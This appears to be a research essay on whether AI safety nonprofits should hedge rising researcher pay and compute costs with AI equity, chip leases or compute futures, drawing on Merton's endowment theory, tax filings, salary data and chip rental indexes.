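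If the gifts and grants behave like $10 million of biotech shares, the institute should buy $16 million more. If they behave like $50 million, it already has nearly twice the exposure it wants and should buy none, even though the scientists' pay is the same in both cases. To decide whether to hold AI stock, a safety nonprofit therefore needs to know both whether researchers become more expensive in an AI boom and how much more its own donors would give.

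### Objections to the model

In a comment published with Merton's chapter, the economist George Constantinides doubted that a university has a single set of preferences. Its professors, students, alumni and trustees want different things, and they need not agree on how much risk to take. A small nonprofit may be closer to the model, but somebody still has to choose γ, and the founder, staff and donors may choose different values.

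Constantinides also questioned whether diversifying is always good for society. He imagined a small rural university that depends on one local industry for its research contracts, students and endowment income. By Merton's reasoning, the university should move its money away from that industry. But if the university exists to serve the industry, society might prefer the opposite. If the industry died, there would be little need for the university, and if the industry flourished, the university would have money when its work was most useful.

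This is close to the argument for mission hedging, and it gives a safety nonprofit a reason to hold AI shares even when its donors hold them too. If AI stalls, the nonprofit's shares and grants may both shrink, but it may also have less work to do. Constantinides thought different universities might rightly follow opposite policies, and he didn't claim that this argument always outweighs the case for diversification.

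Hoxby objects that Merton takes a university's costs and income as given, when they depend partly on the university's choices. A university can change its mix of projects, but it is expensive to build expertise quickly or to replace experts who leave. Similarly, a safety nonprofit can put off work that needs many chips but can't easily replace a team it has let go.

Donors can also respond to how an endowment invests. In Muermann and Smetters's (2019) model, donors who give purely for their own satisfaction adjust their own investments to offset the endowment's, so it makes no difference how the endowment invests, even when its costs are random. If a nonprofit bought AI shares, for example, its donors could sell some of theirs. Muermann and Smetters consider such purely private motives fairly unrealistic, and few donors probably follow a small nonprofit's portfolio closely enough to do this.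 A large donor who talks to the nonprofit regularly is more likely to.

### The missing correlations

Merton's theory gives a reason to hedge whenever an asset is at all correlated with unexpected changes in costs. But he said the practical value of hedging depends on how large the correlations are, which he did not estimate. He also left open which university costs are most worth hedging.

Merton had some reason for doubt, because earlier work on inflation by the economist Zvi Bodie had shown that it is often difficult to build a portfolio of ordinary securities that closely follows the price of a particular good or service. Merton hoped that financial firms would increasingly sell custom contracts that followed such prices more closely. He also considered having universities own dormitories and laboratories, whose value probably follows the cost of teaching and research quite closely. But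 a university can't easily convert a laboratory to another use if its plans change.

### What endowments do

Later research has mostly tested what Merton predicted about income. *Background Risk and University Endowment Funds* (Dimmock, 2012) compared the investments that 605 American universities held in 2003 with how much each university's other income had varied over the previous two decades. Universities with more volatile income held safer endowments, with about 4.3 percentage points more in bonds and other fixed-income investments for each standard deviation increase in volatility.

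This shows caution about income risk in general. Under Merton's substitution effect, universities would also avoid the particular assets that rise and fall with their income, but Dimmock found no sign of that. The correlation between a university's income and the stock market was close to zero on average and didn't predict how much stock its endowment held. He warned that he could measure these correlations only roughly, so the result doesn't rule the effect out.

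Rosen and Sappington (2015), in *What Do University Endowment Managers Worry About?*, followed 729 institutions between 1987 and 2009, so they could compare each university with itself over time. When a university's other income became more variable by one standard deviation, it put about 1.1 percentage points less of its endowment into hedge funds, private equity and other alternative investments. When its expected income rose by one standard deviation, it put in about 7.5 points more, as the wealth effect would predict. Rosen and Sappington mention that Stanford, which gets large gifts from Silicon Valley, might want to hold very few technology stocks, but they don't test whether it does.

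Other nonprofits may not behave like universities. Qu (2020), in *Background risk and nonprofit endowment portfolio volatility*, used tax filings from 2009 to 2016 and also found that universities with riskier income had less volatile endowments. But among museums, schools and hospitals, those with riskier income either had more volatile endowments or showed no clear difference.

The most relevant evidence for a nonprofit that lives on donations comes from *The Risk, Reward, and Asset Allocation of Nonprofit Endowment Funds* (Lo, Matveyev and Zeume, 2025), which uses tax filings from nearly 375,000 American nonprofits, about 40,000 of which had endowments. Donations fell by about 3% for every 1% fall in the stock market. Nonprofits that depended more on donations held less stock, and those whose funding risk was one standard deviation higher held 11 percentage points less in public equity.

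Universities get much of their income from tuition and government, which may be why Dimmock found so little connection between their income and stocks. Donations are much more sensitive to stocks. If a 3% fall in donations were permanent, Merton's procedure would count each dollar of expected donations as about three dollars of stocks. Donations that recover after a bad year would count as much less stock. Aliuddin (2015), in *Donation Risk and Optimal Endowment Portfolio Allocations*, summarizes a study of American giving from 1973 to 2012 in which seven market factors explained 54% of the variation in donation risk. Accounting for that risk changed the best portfolio weights by up to 25%.

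None of this tests whether endowments buy assets that rise with their costs, which are harder to study than income. Dimmock found that universities have so much freedom in classifying their costs that he had to use research spending as a share of income as a rough substitute. A safety nonprofit can list its main costs more easily, but it has only a few years of AI booms to use in estimating how those costs move with AI shares.

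## The pay of AI safety researchers

An AI boom can raise the salary a nonprofit must pay to hire or keep a researcher, but it can also change how much research that person does in a year. If salaries rise by 20% but each researcher produces 50% more, the same amount of research costs about 20% less. Rising salaries alone are therefore not enough to support the cost argument for holding AI stock.

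### How much of the budget is pay

American charities report their wages in yearly tax filings. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates the dangers of AI models, spent about $8.2 million in 2024, half of it on wages, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. The wage figure excludes benefits, payroll taxes, and about $460,000 that six of its staff received from a related organization.

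Two other technical nonprofits report a smaller share. ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc* covers four years of filings by Redwood Research, which works on keeping control of AI systems that might misbehave. Siviq, a website that republishes tax data, itemizes one year of spending by FAR.AI, which does and funds technical safety research.

| Organization | Year | Total spending | Wages | Wages as a share of spending |
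|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 2024 | $8.2 million | $4.1 million | 50% |
| FAR.AI | 2024 | $8.6 million | $2.0 million | 23% |
| Redwood Research | 2021 | $2.3 million | $0.7 million | 29% |
| Redwood Research | 2022 | $12.8 million | $5.1 million | 40% |
| Redwood Research | 2023 | $12.6 million | $3.3 million | 26% |
| Redwood Research | 2024 | $2.9 million | $0.7 million | 25% |

FAR.AI probably spends more than 23% of its money on people. Adding benefits and payroll taxes brings the share to 26%, and excluding the $1.46 million it passed on as research grants brings it to 32%. FAR.AI also paid $973,000 in miscellaneous fees for services, and it says in *We are committed to transparency* that it works with contractors as well as employees. If all those fees went to contractors doing research, people would account for 45% of its spending excluding grants.

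Redwood's figures may have a similar gap. It reported $742,000 in wages for 2024, nearly all of which went to three people. But it spent $2.9 million in total, and some of the other spending may have gone to researchers who weren't employees. Its wage bill also fell by 85% in two years because it employed far fewer people. Changes in a nonprofit's total wage bill are therefore a poor guide to how much a researcher costs.

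With the same staff, a 10% rise in every salary adds 5% to a nonprofit's costs if pay is half of its budget, and 2.5% if pay is a quarter. The invented nonprofit in earlier sections had a typical cost surprise of 15% a year. For pay alone to cause that in a budget like METR's, salaries would typically have to differ from expectations by about 30% a year, much more than researchers' salaries appear to have moved.

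Both FAR.AI and Redwood had savings that the cost argument could apply to. FAR.AI ended 2024 with $19.4 million in savings and temporary cash, a little over two years' spending at that year's rate. Redwood took in only $22,060 in 2024 and paid for nearly all its work from money it already had. Reserves of this size won't last for decades, so AI shares would help only if salaries followed share prices within a few years. Wages in general seem to follow the stock market much more slowly.

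### Salaries from 2022 to 2026

Safety salaries didn't obviously jump when the current AI boom began. In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical work on AI alignment, offered full-time researchers $150,000 to $400,000 (*ARC is hiring!*). In mid-2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4, ARC offered the same range (*ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*), although consumer prices had risen by about 8% since early 2022.

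Redwood's filings show a similar pattern. Ryan Greenblatt, now its chief scientist, earned $292,000 in 2022 and $315,000 in both 2023 and 2024. Its chief executive, Michael Shlegeris, earned about $272,000 in each of the three years. Shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, rose about ninefold between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024.

This is only weak evidence that the boom didn't hurt Redwood, because both men stayed. ProPublica also lists four technical staff who left during 2023. The filings don't explain why, but a nonprofit that loses people to better offers and doesn't replace them can end up doing less research even if its average salary stays flat.

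The record for the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, is even shorter. Its highest reported pay rose 45%, from $221,000 in 2023 to $321,000 in 2024, according to Lucido's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, but that covers only the top of the organization. Three research engineers there earned between $144,000 and $192,000 in 2024, and Lucido has no earlier figures for them. It also has no usable total for the center's spending, so the share that went to staff is unknown.

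The clearest increase is at METR, and it came later. A METR advertisement online by May 2024 offered research engineers $180,000 to $420,000. By December 2025, METR's *Research Stream Lead* offered $250,000 to $450,000, as did its *Member of Technical Staff, Research* in mid-March 2026. METR merged its researcher openings into that second advertisement, and by June it had raised the range to between $285,548 and $503,116 (METR, 2026), an increase of 14% at the bottom and 12% at the top in about three months. METR was also willing to consider paying exceptional researchers much more.

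The midpoint of METR's pay range rose by 31% from 2024 to 2026, from $300,000 to about $394,000. Part of this increase may have come from METR no longer looking for junior engineers, since the bottom of the range rose by 59% and the top by only 20%. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*, from August 2026, offers $402,048 to $578,583, but it is for people who have investigated severe security incidents from start to finish, so the higher figure doesn't show that pay for ordinary safety researchers rose again over the summer.

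### What AI companies pay for similar work

METR's salaries are now close to those at the companies it evaluates. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026) advertised $350,000 to $500,000. OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research* (2026) advertised $295,000 to $445,000 in April, and its *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* (2026) advertised $250,000 to $445,000 in May. Both OpenAI jobs also came with equity and possible bonuses. A nonprofit has no shares to give, so most of the remaining pay gap is probably stock.

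Pay at the very top of the market has risen much faster. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million. *The New York Times* later reported that Meta had recruited a 24-year-old researcher with a package worth about $250 million over four years. Meta made such offers to very few people, and it wanted them to help it catch up in building more capable models. Over roughly the same period, the top of METR's advertised pay range rose from $420,000 to $450,000, or 7%. If Meta's bidding affected ordinary safety salaries, the effect was small or slow.

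The way a nonprofit sets its salaries also affects how closely they follow those at AI companies. In December 2026, METR promised on its *Careers* page that its base salaries were competitive with those at top AI labs. An earlier advertisement, *METR is hiring ML Research Engineers and Scientists*, instead compared METR's pay with that of technology jobs in the San Francisco Bay Area, excluding equity. FAR.AI told the tax authorities that it bases its salaries on those at nonprofits of similar size, field and location. If salaries at AI companies jumped, METR's would probably rise first, and FAR.AI's only after other nonprofits had raised theirs.

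### How a rise in share prices reaches salaries

AI companies pay researchers partly in stock, which usually vests (becomes the employee's to keep) over about four years. Suppose a company pays a safety researcher a salary of $400,000 and has also promised her shares currently worth $400,000 a year. If the company's value rises by 50%, those shares are worth $600,000 a year. A nonprofit that wants to hire her must then compete with total pay of $1 million a year instead of $800,000, even though the company has not given her a raise.

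The effect on people who haven't joined yet is less direct. Companies usually decide how many dollars of stock to offer and then work out the number of shares from the current price, so a higher valuation doesn't automatically make a new offer bigger. But it does mean the company's owners give up a smaller share of the company to make a bigger offer than they would have at the lower valuation. A grant of $1.6 million is 0.016% of a company worth $10 billion, but only 0.008% of one worth $20 billion.

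Next comes the question of how much of the increase the nonprofit has to match. Write s for the share of its budget that goes to pay, P for the salary it pays a researcher, E for the yearly value of the stock that the researcher could get elsewhere, and φ (phi) for the amount by which the nonprofit has to raise its salary when the outside offer improves by a dollar. Then for every 1% rise in the value of the stock, the cost of the same team rises as a share of the whole budget by

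s × φ × E/P percent

With E and P both at $400,000, s at one half and φ at 0.2, this comes to 0.1%. So if AI companies gain 50% in value, the outside offer rises by $200,000, the nonprofit adds $40,000 to a $400,000 salary, and its budget goes up by 5%.

This number is also the hedge ratio, because the formula ρ × σc/σe from the first section gives the percentage by which costs tend to rise when AI equity gains 1%. A nonprofit with a $10 million budget and a ratio of 0.1 would hold $1 million of AI equity, which in the example would gain the $500,000 needed to cover the extra pay. This assumes that the shares it holds move one for one with the value of the companies competing for its staff, and that its other costs are unrelated to AI share prices.

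| What the nonprofit adds for each extra dollar offered elsewhere | AI equity to hold if pay is 25% of a $10 million budget | AI equity to hold if pay is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $0 |
| 20 cents | $500,000 | $1 million |
| 50 cents | $1.25 million | $2.5 million |

The $1 million holding would give little protection, though. If AI equity has a volatility of 30%, a ratio of 0.1 means that its unexpected moves typically change the nonprofit's costs by 3%. If the nonprofit's total costs have a volatility of 15%, their correlation with AI equity is 3/15, or 0.2, and the best hedge removes only 0.2², or 4%, of the variance in costs.

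### Why nonprofit salaries may not follow

Many safety researchers work for much less than they could earn elsewhere. Siviq lists a research scientist and a research engineer at FAR.AI who each earned a base salary of about $135,000 in 2024, when METR was offering engineers up to $420,000. People who take such jobs have shown that they care about more than money, so a nonprofit may be able to keep them even if their pay rises far less than AI stock does. For a nonprofit staffed mostly by such people, φ could be close to zero.

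Nonprofit pay may not stay at its current level if the gap with AI company pay keeps growing. A researcher who would turn down an extra $200,000 a year might not turn down an extra $2 million, especially if they have children or a mortgage. A nonprofit could therefore pay the same salaries for several years and then suddenly lose half its team. It would then need money to replace them, and that need would have been hard to predict from past salaries.

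A rise in AI stock also makes some current and former employees of AI companies rich enough to work for less. Suppose someone at an AI company has $3 million in vested shares, and another $400,000 vests each year. If the company doubles in value, her vested shares are worth $6 million. By spending 4% of that a year she could live on $240,000, compared with $120,000 before, so she may no longer need much of a salary. (She could also donate some of the money, which would affect the nonprofit's income as well as its costs.)

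But the shares that vest each year are now worth $800,000, so leaving has become more expensive too. Early employees who already own most of their shares are more likely to feel free to leave than recent hires. People may also have to wait for a chance to sell, since shares in a private company are hard to turn into cash. There are no public data on how many wealthy former employees take low-paid safety jobs, so it isn't clear whether they lower the cost of hiring experienced researchers in a boom or only make it rise less.

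Rapid progress can also frighten people into leaving AI companies. In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged employees who care about safety to leave the leading companies. If many do, nonprofits will have more experienced applicants to choose from, probably without having to raise salaries. It is unclear how many have followed his advice, and some who leave may prefer government or university jobs.

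If this happened, a nonprofit would probably want to hire more people, so its total spending might rise even though researchers' pay had not. Wanting money for those hires is a reason for mission hedging rather than cost hedging.

### When AI does part of the research

The cost of research can fall even as researchers' pay rises. Suppose a project used to take 1,000 hours of work at $200 an hour, or $200,000. AI agents now do enough of the work that a researcher has to spend only 400 hours on it, and running the agents costs $30,000. The AI boom has also raised the researcher's pay by 30%, to $260 an hour. The project now costs $104,000 for the researcher and $30,000 for the agents, or $134,000 in total, about a third less than before.

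More generally, let g be the rise in pay, f the fraction of hours saved, and a the cost of the agents as a fraction of the project's original cost. The project gets cheaper if

(1 + g)(1 − f) + a < 1

In the example, the left side is 1.3 × 0.4 + 0.15, or 0.67. If the agents saved only a fifth of the hours at the same cost, the left side would be 1.3 × 0.8 + 0.15, or 1.19, and the project would become 19% more expensive.

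This matters for Merton's rule, under which an institution hedges the cost of one unit of an activity and chooses what the unit is. If the unit is a year of a researcher's time, an unexpected boom probably makes it more expensive, which gives the nonprofit some reason to hold AI equity. If the unit is a finished piece of research, the boom may make it cheaper. Its cost would then be negatively correlated with AI equity, so the variance-minimizing holding would be negative and the nonprofit would have no cost reason to own the shares.

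A nonprofit ultimately cares about research results, so the second unit is better in principle. It is hard to apply because the research worth doing changes as AI advances. Cheaper tests of last year's models don't replace tests of this year's, which may need new methods and more human judgment. METR describes incidents involving tens of thousands of actions by AI agents, too many for people to read by hand. It wants investigators to build AI tools that sort through the records, and it is offering them higher pay than its ordinary technical staff. AI saves these investigators a lot of reading, but it also creates the incidents and makes people who can investigate them more valuable.

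A nonprofit can benefit from cheaper research only if it can rearrange its work. It might need fewer programmers but the same number of senior researchers, whose salaries are rising fastest. It would save little at first if it couldn't change its staff because of contracts or a wish to keep the team together.

### Too few years to estimate a correlation

No public record is long enough to estimate how safety salaries move with AI equity. Redwood has the longest record of the four nonprofits, with filings for 2021 to 2024. Its three leaders each received only $56,250 in 2021, which looks like part of a year's pay. That leaves three comparable years, or two yearly changes. FAR.AI has filings for 2022 to 2024, but it was incorporated only in October 2022. METR has one filing, and the Center for AI Safety's record has two years of top pay. A correlation calculated from two yearly changes is almost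 always exactly 1 or −1, because a straight line fits any two points.

A few more years of data wouldn't help much. If a researcher collected five yearly changes and found a correlation of 0.3, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.8 to 0.9. A correlation of 0.3 would need about 44 yearly changes to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Adding more nonprofits would not solve the problem, since they all faced the same AI share prices in the same years. Salaries at twenty nonprofits would be better evidence about pay in 2023, but they would still cover only one yearly change in share prices.

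METR's job advertisements appear more often than tax filings, but the jobs in them keep changing. The advertisements also don't show which raises METR had already planned, and planned raises would appear to move with any share price that rose over the same period.

The effect of outside offers on pay, φ, may be easier to estimate, because every hire provides some evidence about it. A nonprofit that makes twenty job offers a year could ask candidates what other offers they have, and record who accepts and at what salary. But candidates with larger outside offers may be better researchers, whom the nonprofit would have paid more anyway. To avoid that problem, it could track how much pay its current staff ask for, and who leaves, in the months after a big AI company jumps in value.

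## The price of compute and ways to hedge it directly

Compute looks easier to hedge than researchers' pay, because chips have a market rental price and a nonprofit can sign a contract that fixes what it will pay. But "the price of compute" can mean the rent of a particular chip, the price of a given amount of computation or the total cost of studying the newest models, and these can move in different directions.

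### Rents, computation and the total bill

Suppose a safety group runs its experiments on an older chip that rents for $2 an hour. A year later the same chip rents for $1.80, or 10% less, but the group has moved to a newer one that rents for $4 and does four times as much work per hour. A given amount of computation now costs half as much. However, the newest models are larger, and a useful study of them takes three times as much computation as last year's did, so the group's bill has risen by 50%.

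If r is the hourly rent of the chips a group uses, e is the work each chip does in an hour, and W is the amount of work its research needs, then its bill is

r × W / e

Newspapers mostly report r, and financial contracts can fix it. A nonprofit's budget depends on all three.

A higher chip rent doesn't necessarily mean more expensive computation. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* lists the median on-demand rent (with no long-term commitment) in November 2026 as $3.92 an hour for Nvidia's H100 chip and $7.99 for its newer B200. The B200 is therefore cheaper for any job it finishes more than about twice as fast as the H100.

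Groups that study closed models usually pay the developer for each token (a short piece of text that the model reads or writes), so chip rents affect them only indirectly. At $5 per million tokens, a test that uses a billion tokens costs $5,000. If the price halves but newer AI agents work longer and use five billion tokens, the same kind of test costs $12,500.

In Merton's terms, a group that wants to repeat experiments of a fixed size should hedge r/e, while one that must keep up with the newest models should hedge its whole compute bill. There seems to be no public data series for either, and almost all the available data are about rents.

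### What chips have rented for

The H100 has the longest useful price record. The chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers of compute about prices under contracts of different lengths. It also publishes a composite index that combines the survey with cloud companies' posted prices and gives the biggest clouds the most weight (*GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*).

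| Period | One-year contract (middle of range) | Composite index |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $3.05 | No figure |
| Second half of 2023 | $2.98 | $6.62 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $2.00 | $3.91 |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $1.78 | $2.82 |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | $2.80 |
| April 2026 | $2.40 | No figure |

One-year rents fell by 44% between early 2023 and October 2025, then rose by 38% in five months. The composite showed none of that rise. Cloud companies tend to keep their posted on-demand prices unchanged for months, so in a shortage, chips sell out before those prices rise. By February 2026, SemiAnalysis listed on-demand H100s as sold out.

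Before late 2025, most people in the industry expected H100 rental prices to drop considerably as newer chips arrived, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). A nonprofit that had budgeted for a drop to $1.40 an hour would have been 95 cents an hour short, which is more than the 65-cent rise itself.

More recent figures come from Sarı, who collects posted prices from 75 providers. The median hourly price for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. Over the same period, the median rose from $1.35 to $1.60 for chips from 2020 to 2023 and fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for older chips.

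The first of these increases overstates how much rental prices rose. The newest group contains four chips, and its November figure is the midpoint between AMD's MI300X at $2.92 and the B200 at $7.99. In October 2024, the MI300X was probably the only one of the four available to rent. If so, its rental price rose by 38%, and most of the 157% increase came from more expensive chips joining the group.

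Trackers also disagree because they cover different sellers and contracts. In early November, on-demand listings for one chip, the H200, ran from $2.09 an hour at a small provider to $13.78 at Microsoft. Sarı takes the median of posted prices, which leaves out privately negotiated contracts, while SemiAnalysis's one-year series consists almost entirely of them. Sarı's H100 median of $3.92 in November therefore doesn't show that rents rose by two-thirds after March. A nonprofit can track its own costs better by keeping its invoices and quotes than by following any one index.

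### AI shares when rents moved

In the two clearest episodes so far, AI shares and chip rents did not rise together.

Nvidia's shares rose ninefold from the end of 2022 to the end of 2024, while the one-year rental price of its main AI chip fell by about a third. Nvidia earned more because it sold far more chips, and the extra supply lowered rents. A nonprofit that held Nvidia shares as a hedge over those years would have made a lot of money while the cost it was hedging against fell.

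AI chip rents rose in spring 2026, but some of the shares most exposed to them did not. SemiAnalysis found that shares of CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, which rent out AI chips, were near the bottom of their range for the previous six to twelve months, despite what it considered clear evidence of scarcity. Investors still expected an eventual glut. Companies whose chips were already on multi-year leases at fixed rents also couldn't charge more until those leases ended.

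Part of the shortage had little to do with progress in AI. Memory prices had soared, server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some cloud companies delayed or dropped new data centers because the returns no longer looked good. This kind of shock raises the price a nonprofit pays to rent compute and hurts the companies that would otherwise expand.

Demand was growing quickly too. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to more than $25 billion in about three months, but the company was private at the time, so an ordinary nonprofit couldn't have bought its shares. A basket that also held Nvidia or the largest cloud companies might have done better than the three chip-rental firms. Two episodes involving different companies can't establish a correlation, but they give reason to doubt that AI equity and rents have a strong positive one.

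### Free and discounted compute

Some safety groups pay less than the market rate for computing, or nothing. The Center for AI Safety began giving outside safety researchers free access to a computing cluster in 2023. Anthropic has given safety researchers free credits to use its models. In January 2024 the US government began a pilot of a National AI Research Resource, through which agencies and companies donated computing time to American researchers.

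A gift of compute hours protects a nonprofit from rising prices better than a gift of dollar credit. A $100,000 credit buys about 58,800 hours on an H100 at $1.70 an hour, but only about 42,600 at $2.35. A gift of 58,800 hours doesn't shrink when the rental price rises, so it is a nearly perfect hedge while it lasts.

Donated compute may not last through a shortage. In early 2026 AI developers were renewing leases on their old chips and renting more from the same market that smaller customers use. A developer that is short of compute gives up more by donating an hour of it than it did a year earlier, and it may cut the donation just when the nonprofit would have to pay the most to replace it. A group that evaluates a company's models might also hesitate to publish a damaging result if it depends on that company for compute.

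Governments could be steadier donors of compute, but when they promise access, they don't always mean free access. The CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) notes that the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan recommends improving the financial market for large-scale compute so that startups and academics can get it. A better market would help a nonprofit that can afford to rent compute at the market price and wants to fix that price in advance.

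### Reserving chips

The simplest way to fix the rent on chips is to sign a lease. Suppose a nonprofit needs 100 H100s running all year, or 876,000 chip-hours. These would cost $1,489,200 at the October 2025 one-year rent of $1.70 per chip-hour, and $2,058,600 at the March 2026 rent of $2.35, a difference of $569,400. A nonprofit that signed in October would have avoided the whole increase for a year, without relying on a correlation between rents and the price of another asset.

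It would also have had the chips. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half the providers it asked had sold out. Shares and futures pay money, but in a severe shortage money may not be enough to get a cluster in time for an experiment.

The nonprofit gives up the savings if rents fall. By October 2025, one that had agreed in early 2023 to pay $3 an hour for three years would have been paying 76% more than the going one-year rate. The pension fund's bond had the same tradeoff, but a research group may also find halfway through a lease that it needs different or fewer chips. Jasper Zhang, who runs the compute company Hyperbolic, has proposed a market where customers could resell unused reservations, according to EconoTimes' *Hyperbolic CEO Proposes Market for Reselling Unused GPU Capacity* (2026). Some renters already sublet parts of their clusters, which is easy during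 a shortage but probably much harder in a glut, when more renters would want to sublet.

How much to reserve depends on how steadily the group uses its chips. In November 2026 the median rent for an H100 was $3.26 an hour reserved and $3.92 on demand. A reserved chip costs $3.26 an hour whether or not anyone is using it, so it saves money only if the group uses it more than 83% of the time (3.26/3.92). The two medians come from different sets of providers, so any one provider's discount could be larger or smaller. For the B300, Nvidia's newest chip in the index, the medians were $5.02 reserved and $9.32 on demand, so the break-even point was only 54%.

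A group whose use rises before deadlines and falls after them could reserve the chips it nearly always needs and rent the rest when needed. For work that can stop and restart, it could use spot capacity, which the provider can take back at short notice. In November, spot capacity cost about 46% less than on-demand capacity for both the newest and the middle group of chips. But spot prices offer no protection in a shortage. In early 2026, customers were competing to pay Amazon $14 an hour for spot B200s.

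### Prepaying and buying

Most leases of three months or more require some payment in advance, typically 25%, which would have been $372,300 on the October lease. Paying more up front may get the nonprofit a lower rent or a place in the queue, but it is also a loan to the cloud company. Many of these companies borrow heavily to buy chips. If one failed, the nonprofit could lose both its prepayment and the compute. This would be most likely in an AI slump, when donors who own AI shares might also be giving less.

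Prepaying for compute fixes its price only if the contract names the chips and the hourly rate. A prepaid balance of dollar credits at a cloud company, like a donated credit, doesn't fix the price, because the company can raise its hourly rate before the customer spends the credits.

A nonprofit could go further and buy the chips. This resembles Merton's suggestion that a university might own its laboratories, except that a nonprofit can rent out its spare chips. When rents rise, the chips become more valuable, so the nonprofit gains even if it decides to do less computing.

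As an invented example, suppose 100 H100s cost $3 million with their servers and networking, last four years, and each cost 60 cents an hour for power, space and repairs. Over four years they supply 3,504,000 chip-hours at a total cost of about $1.46 per chip-hour. If the nonprofit uses them only half the time and can't rent them out the rest of the time, each chip-hour it uses costs about $2.91.

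The purchase would put nearly a third of a $10 million reserve into one generation of hardware. In 2025 many analysts thought cloud companies were too optimistic in assuming their chips would stay useful for six years. The shortage a few months later made old chips valuable again, so their resale value is hard to predict. The work of running a small data center is probably reason enough for most safety groups to lease.

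### Futures on chip rents

A lease ties the nonprofit to particular machines, whereas a futures contract on compute rental prices would let it lock in a price and still choose its provider or decide not to rent at all.

CME Group, which runs some of the world's largest derivatives exchanges, has proposed two such contracts, one for the H100 and one for the B200. Each covers 730 chip-hours, or one chip for one month, according to its *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026). CME planned to list contracts for each of the next 36 months. They settle in cash. For each contract, the nonprofit receives 730 times the difference if the rental index ends above the price at which it bought, and pays 730 times the difference if the index ends below that price.

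To cover 100 H100s for a year, the nonprofit would buy 100 contracts for each of the twelve months, or 1,200 in all. Suppose it could buy them all at $1.70 and the index then rose to $2.35 and stayed there:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Rent for 876,000 chip-hours at $2.35 | $2,058,600 |
| Gain on 1,200 contracts at $474.50 each | −$569,400 |
| Net cost | $1,489,200 |

The nonprofit ends up paying $1.70 an hour, as it would have with the lease. CME would charge nonmembers $5.50 to buy each contract and $1.35 to settle it, or $8,220 for all 1,200. That is about one cent per chip-hour, before broker fees.

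In practice, contracts for later months would probably have different prices. Traders can store oil, so they can buy it now to sell later, which keeps futures prices close to today's price plus the cost of storage. Nobody can store an unused chip-hour, so the price of a future on next October's rent would depend mostly on what traders expected the rent to be, plus or minus some payment for taking risk. If everyone expected rents to double, the nonprofit could only lock in the doubled rent.

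#### The review of CME's contracts

CME Group announced plans for compute futures in May 2026. In August, CME Group (2026) set October 5 as the launch date, subject to review by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets. Eight days after the August announcement, the CFTC asked the public whether compute was ready for futures trading.

The CFTC worried that buyers and sellers negotiate most rental prices privately, that prices vary widely between providers and regions, and that there is no agreed standard unit of compute. It also asked whether a large provider could manipulate an index by changing a posted rate or moving its capacity elsewhere. CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, questioned the length of the review when the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product, as Bautzer reported in *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on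 compute futures* (2026).

Campbell reported in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* that by September, approval clearly would not come in time for the launch. The CFTC extended its review deadline by 45 days to November 9, citing "novel or complex issues". Srinivasan reported in *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (2026) that the agency received more than 100 responses to its questions.

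It is unclear whether the CFTC made a decision by the deadline. On November 15, CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy* still described the contracts as pending regulatory review and due to launch later in the year. Intercontinental Exchange, a rival of CME, has announced similar futures with the compute-pricing company Ornn, also subject to approval. A nonprofit setting its 2027 budget can't yet count on either exchange's futures being available.

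#### When the index and the invoice differ

Even if the contracts are approved, they would leave basis risk, the risk that the index and the price a nonprofit pays move differently. CME's indexes track hourly on-demand rental prices at smaller, specialized cloud companies. A nonprofit that rents from Amazon or Microsoft, or signs one-year leases, pays a different price.

The hedge could fail to cover any of the rent increase it was meant to offset. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the one-year rent rose by 65 cents while SemiAnalysis's composite fell by 4 cents. With 1,200 contracts on that composite, the nonprofit would have lost $35,040 on its hedge on top of paying $569,400 more in rent. CME's contracts use an index from another company, Silicon Data, which may follow contract rents more closely. But any index of on-demand prices can stay flat while chips are sold out, which is when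 a buyer most needs the money.

Groups that pay by the token face an even wider gap between their costs and the available hedges. The Hyperliquid Policy Center, an advocacy group, asked the CFTC in October to allow futures on token prices as well as on compute rental prices, according to EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026). Token futures would suit a nonprofit that tests closed models if the index followed the prices of the models it tests.

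#### Cash calls

A futures exchange collects losses daily. Suppose that soon after the nonprofit bought its contracts, the hourly rent for every month of the coming year fell by 65 cents. The nonprofit would owe $569,400 within days, while its cheaper rent would save it only $47,450 a month. By the end of the year it would be no worse off than if it had signed a lease, but it would need enough cash to pay the losses up front, as the British pension funds did in 2022.

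It would also have to put down a deposit, called margin, when it bought the contracts. If the exchange required 20% of their value, the deposit would be about $298,000. A nonprofit with several million dollars in short-term bonds could manage both payments. One that lives from grant to grant probably couldn't, and would be safer with a lease.

### How AI equity compares

Futures contracts are small enough for small groups to use. One contract covers a single chip for a month, so a group with eight chips could cover a year with 96 contracts. Leases can be harder to get in small amounts. During the shortage, some large specialized clouds stopped renting out single servers, which usually hold eight chips.

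| | What can go wrong with the match | Cash needed | Smallest practical size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lease | The group needs fewer chips, or different ones | About 25% in advance, then regular payments | Usually one server |
| Buying chips | Newer chips make them obsolete | The full price in advance | One server |
| Futures | The index differs from the rent the group pays | Margin, and any losses daily | One chip for one month |
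| AI equity | Shares fall or stand still while rents rise | The full price of the shares, with no later calls | One share |

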